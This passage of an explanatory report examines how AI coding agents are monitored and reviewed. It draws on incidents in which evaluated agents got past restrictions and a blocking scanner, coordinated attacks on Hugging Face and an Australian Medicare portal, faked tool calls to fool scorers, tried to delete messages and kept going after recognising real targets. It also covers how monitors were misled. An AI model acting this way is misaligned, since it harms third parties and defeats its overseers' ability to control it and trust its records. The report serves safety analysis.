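Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of three. Auto-review approved 99% of requests, compared with the 97% of prompts that Claude Code's users approve. An approval rate doesn't show whether a reviewer is careful, so the reviewer has to be tested on actions already known to be harmful. On synthetic cases, Auto-review refused 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. The refusal rate for prompt injections fell to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering were included. Trębacz and colleagues say this was mainly because the missed cases weren't serious enough to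 refuse.

These figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17% miss rate, which came from real incidents. People and automated attackers also found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues don't expect any such system to offer guarantees.

Auto-review examines fewer actions than auto mode because shell commands that stay inside the sandbox never reach it. The edit to `objects.json` would have gone unreviewed in both systems if the file was in a directory where Codex is allowed to write. The sandbox still limits what an unreviewed command can do directly.

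### Review after the action

OpenAI's security staff also investigate what Codex has already done. In *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*, OpenAI (2026) describes the process:

1. Security software on an employee's computer raises an alert about something unusual that Codex did.
2. An AI triage agent reads the Codex logs, including the original request, the tool calls and their results, the approvals and any blocked network connections.
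3. The security team reads the triage agent's analysis and decides whether the behavior was expected, a harmless mistake or a reason to escalate.

The triage agent has the evidence that auto mode's classifier lacks. If an agent had cancelled a colleague's job, the logged tool results could show who owned it. The review never delays the agent, but it happens after the job has been cancelled, and only if the first step produces an alert. A command that cancels the wrong job looks much like one that cancels the right job, so the security software might not produce an alert.

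OpenAI's description doesn't give the share of runs the team reviews, the delay before a review begins or the number of cases the team escalates. Without knowing the delay, readers can't estimate how much of a loss a review could still recover.

OpenAI later used a two-week pause in training partly to extend the coverage of its monitoring systems, according to its post of August 18, 2026, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. In September, it listed "universal monitoring of full trajectories" among its precautions for developing and using GPT-6 Astra and similar models internally. Monitoring every run removes the dependence on an initial alert. Whether it can also prevent harm depends on how quickly a person or an automated system acts on an alarm. At least one of OpenAI's monitors, described in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026),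 can pause a session.

OpenAI's monitoring for Astra includes the model's reasoning, which Anthropic withholds from its classifier. Anthropic regards the two approaches as complementary. A check on actions can stop a model that hides its intentions if the action itself breaks a rule. A monitor that reads the reasoning can detect a harmful plan while each action still looks innocent. A persuasive excuse could mislead that monitor too, but a monitor with the full record can compare the excuse with what the tools returned.

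## What incidents show about monitoring and logs

OpenAI built one of its trajectory monitors after a model misbehaved in ways that checks on single actions had failed to stop. The model was designed to work alone for very long periods, and OpenAI had opened it to limited internal use. After the failures, OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on what it had observed, added the monitor and restored limited access.

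### The long-running model

In one internal test, the model was instructed to post its results only on Slack, but it followed the benchmark's own instructions, which asked for results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. It spent about an hour getting past the restrictions on outside access, where earlier models had given up. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but this did almost nothing to contain the method because other participants had already read it. Six later record-setting submissions cite the post.

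In another case, the model tried to retrieve private solutions that other systems had submitted to the problem it was working on. A scanner blocked the first attempt. The model then found a way past the scanner, and stated openly in its reasoning and its comments to the user that it meant to do so. OpenAI concluded that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even though nobody would approve the outcome. A check that received only the later attempt would have no record of the earlier block or the model's stated aim.

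The new monitor checks the run as it happens for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. If it finds any, it pauses the session and alerts the user, who can inspect the run and let it continue if the alarm was false. This safeguard depends on the user's judgment, and OpenAI has published no figures on how often users wrongly let a paused run continue.

OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated all the misses as low in severity. In one miss, the model issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on the machine. The low rating seems partly due to luck, because the command timed out before it ran.

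OpenAI gives no dates for the failures or the pause, so the detection delay is unknown. When it published the account on July 20, 2026, it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access. That same day, its security staff found evidence that other OpenAI agents had broken into another company. Those agents were running in evaluations, where OpenAI had done much less monitoring of this kind.

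### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. The agents that attacked it were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can exploit flaws in software. Most of them ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives this sequence:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent in training leaves the first message for other agents on a shared internal service |
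| About May 26 | An OpenAI team observes message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to an ExploitGym evaluation, and on-call staff advise that the evaluation need not stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders find that agents had gained administrator control of the service. They take it offline and rebuild it |
| July 7 | Cyber evaluations resume |
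| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses a breach |
| July 19 | A second security alert leads OpenAI to stop the evaluations |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach and informs Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly |

OpenAI had useful evidence two weeks before the breach. The June 27 alert worked, and the responders correctly identified its source, including the message board, but the decision that followed was a failure. Even after the July 5 discovery, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know that the message board existed or why it mattered.

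Data first leaked from a Hugging Face server on July 11, a little over eight days before the July 19 alert. That alert concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems, so the delay might have been longer if the agents had attacked only Hugging Face. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, citing people familiar with the investigation, also reports that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was over. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but as a customer asking whether the breach affected its own data.

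Responders began stopping the evaluations about five and a half hours after the July 19 alert, and in that time agents read 956 secrets from a store of OpenAI's credentials. A same-day response would be fast for most kinds of log review, but it was too slow to prevent those reads.

### What a guardrail could have stopped

OpenAI says its current monitor, which reads the agents' reasoning as well as their actions, would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. It also says it ran Codex's automatic reviewer, another of its current guardrails, on a set of the recorded runs and found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one.

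Both claims are plausible, but OpenAI made them after it knew what to look for. It doesn't say how many runs it tested or how many legitimate actions the reviewer would have flagged. These false alarms matter more than usual because the legitimate task in ExploitGym is attacking software. OpenAI says its production safeguards against cyber misuse would have flagged the agents' work on the benchmark, so they would also have interfered with the evaluation. A more useful check would distinguish attacks on the assigned target from attacks on anything else. Network limits can do part of this, and OpenAI now requires two independent layers of them for high-risk work.

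An earlier page would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and on June 27 nobody stopped the evaluation. OpenAI has therefore changed what happens when responders are unsure:

1. The monitoring system aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour.
2. If the paged teams can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
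3. OpenAI is building a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

On July 11 and 12, the agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. A pause within an hour of the first sign would have prevented most of that, but a review the next morning would have come too late.

### How investigators worked out who took part

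OpenAI invited outside researchers to study the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The researchers' main sources were a copy of the message board's contents and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

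The copy came from a storage area with about 20 million entries, most of which weren't messages. The agents started each message with the same two letters, so the researchers could narrow the entries to about 1.2 million. They assembled these, many of which were fragments of larger files, into more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI then searched its transcripts for those letters and the storage area's name together. The letters had become an accidental session identifier, linking runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate.

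Wijk and colleagues matched messages to the actions that wrote and read them, and found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. To check for missing agents, they looked for the action behind each of 100 randomly chosen messages. They concluded that their transcripts came from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity.

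The two companies also had to join their records by matching details, because neither had planned a common identifier. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after its breach. An OpenAI server name and the agents' outside storage account also appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.

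### Why the agents attacked

Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved in OpenAI's tests, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents had worked out how to produce the answers the benchmark expected. But they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way, so they wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues think this was the main motive for the attack, ahead of stealing solutions.

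OpenAI's report puts more weight on stealing solutions as the motive, as does the account in Fortune (2026) of Hugging Face's technical postmortem, published in July. Either motive could lead an agent to open the same files, so a log of actions can't show which one it had. The agents' reasoning is better evidence, although a model's explanation of its own behavior is still only a declared link, in the terms used for audit trails. The agents feared a check that, as far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI never ran. A log of tool calls would not show this mistaken belief.

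### What the records left uncertain

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no timestamps for individual actions. Wijk and colleagues estimated when each action happened and checked their method against 20 tool calls for which OpenAI retrieved exact times. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, so the researchers had a little over 90% of what the agents did on the board. A large group of runs ended together early on July 12, and the researchers don't know why.

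About 7% of the transcripts contained faked tool calls, where the record shows one command but the agent ran another. The researchers found only small, obvious tests by agents trying to fool the scorer, but a larger deception that succeeded would by design be hard to find. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors use. The two accounts may refer to different logs.

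The message board had a similar weakness. OpenAI copied it on July 20, after agents had gained administrator access to the service that stored it. The researchers saw agents try to delete messages and fail, but they had no transcripts from the few days before the copy.

No team could have read all this material in six days, so the researchers gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. The model made errors that they didn't notice for some time. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had given a malicious code change a harmless description, and the analysis didn't make clear that the description was deceptive. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents under investigation, and the researchers couldn't rule out that it misled them. A trajectory monitor that uses a language model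 could make similar mistakes, and people would have far less time to check its work.

OpenAI also limited what the outside researchers could examine. It set the dates, excluded the later attack on its own systems and could redact information that wasn't public. Wijk and colleagues took no payment and report that they explain in the text any removal by OpenAI that was important to their conclusions. They didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, so their work doesn't confirm its claims about better guardrails.

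### The Medicare portal

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI searched its old records for other misbehavior. It found that on June 18 (June 19 in Australia), an agent had gained unauthorized access to a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program.

The agent was researching medical spending in an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on documents that the Australian government released in November, reports that the agent first failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then turned to the portal. The documents make it possible to measure each delay, using Australian time:

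| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the access on June 19 to OpenAI's internal record of it, made by August 12 | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email of September 10 | 29 days |
| From the email to the first time the agency's security staff looked at it | About 35 hours |
| From the email to the prime minister's office learning of the breach | 9 days |
| From the email to the public announcement on September 24 | 14 days |

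The longest delay came before OpenAI identified the incident, even though it already had the record. Its review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so finding one breach took a large search. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributes the next 29 days to validating and investigating the facts. OpenAI then wrote to the agency's mailbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day.

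Government systems had missed the breach, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the investigation would also examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). At first, the government depended on OpenAI's records both to learn of the breach and to assess the damage. OpenAI reported that the agent had read parts of program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. It found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The agency's staff confirmed on September 15 that the portal had the weakness OpenAI described, but this doesn't establish everything the agent did with it.

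The damage appears to have been small, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. If the agent had taken patient records, the patients would have gone almost 12 weeks without a warning, and a log that OpenAI kept from the first day would not have shortened that wait.

A live monitor might have caught the agent sooner. Albanese said that the portal had repeatedly refused the agent's requests before the agent found a way around the refusals. A guardrail could pause a run when an agent keeps pursuing data that a website has refused to give it. This rule would need testing for false alarms, because web research involves many harmless refusals, such as login pages and broken links. It would also need to cover internal tests, where this agent ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's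 public models.

### Anthropic's review of old runs

Anthropic also reviewed its logs because of the Hugging Face incident, as *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes. The review began on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. That same day, Anthropic found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By July 24 it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. It notified its testing partner and the affected organizations on July 27 and published its account on July 30.

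The old logs revealed the breaches within about a day of someone looking. By then, the earliest record had gone unexamined for 12 to 16 weeks, depending on when in April the breach occurred. The two organizations Anthropic had reached by July 30 hadn't noticed anything either.

Only six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed were involved in the incidents. A monitor that wrongly flagged 0.4% of runs would have raised about 560 false alarms alongside those six. Anthropic could search for an easier signal, which was any contact with the internet. The evaluations were supposed to have no internet access, so such contact was suspicious whatever the agent was doing.

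A check that compared each action with the task would have had trouble catching the agents' attacks on real companies, because the attacks looked like the assigned work. The task was to break into a computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt said that everything was a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left the connection open.

The agents' reasoning held better clues. In all four runs that affected one company, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognized that the system was real but continued. The runs reached several hundred rows of the company's data. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 noted that publishing a harmful software package would be a real attack if the internet were real, then persuaded itself that the internet wasn't real. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. A monitor that read the reasoning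 could have paused the run before publication. Claude Code's action classifier is designed to ignore the agent's text. In the third incident, an internal research model stopped by itself once it concluded that its target was real.

Anthropic says monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner, and that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behavior. It reports no replay or error rates to support the claim about safeguards. As with ExploitGym, safeguards that block hacking in general would probably have blocked much of the intended exercise too.

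### Cases that are missing from the public record

Most of what is known about these incidents comes from the companies whose agents caused them, and companies don't report everything. In September 2026, outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI agents on a little-used German wiki for software developers. They rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI could not withhold that history because it belonged to a third party. The company later acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behavior. The agents' activity had stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from addresses linked to OpenAI, and the researchers infer that staff already knew.

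The cases also come mainly from tests. The agents involved in the Hugging Face, Medicare and Anthropic incidents all ran with reduced safeguards, so we can't infer from their failures how often a guarded product would fail. *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* (Cai) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed further incidents from its own tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models, including activity directed at real people. Harm in ordinary use can be much smaller but still permanent. Australia's cyber security agency, ASD (2026), describes an assistant that booked gym classes for its user earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the change.

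Nobody has published a count of incidents that monitoring prevented. Successful blocks rarely make the news, while a breach may lead to a 91-page investigation, so public incidents make monitoring look worse than it is. Companies could publish how often their monitors paused a run, how many pauses a reviewer judged correct, and what the agent was about to do. Those figures would still somewhat overstate the harm avoided, because some of the stopped actions would have failed anyway, like the command that timed out in OpenAI's replay.
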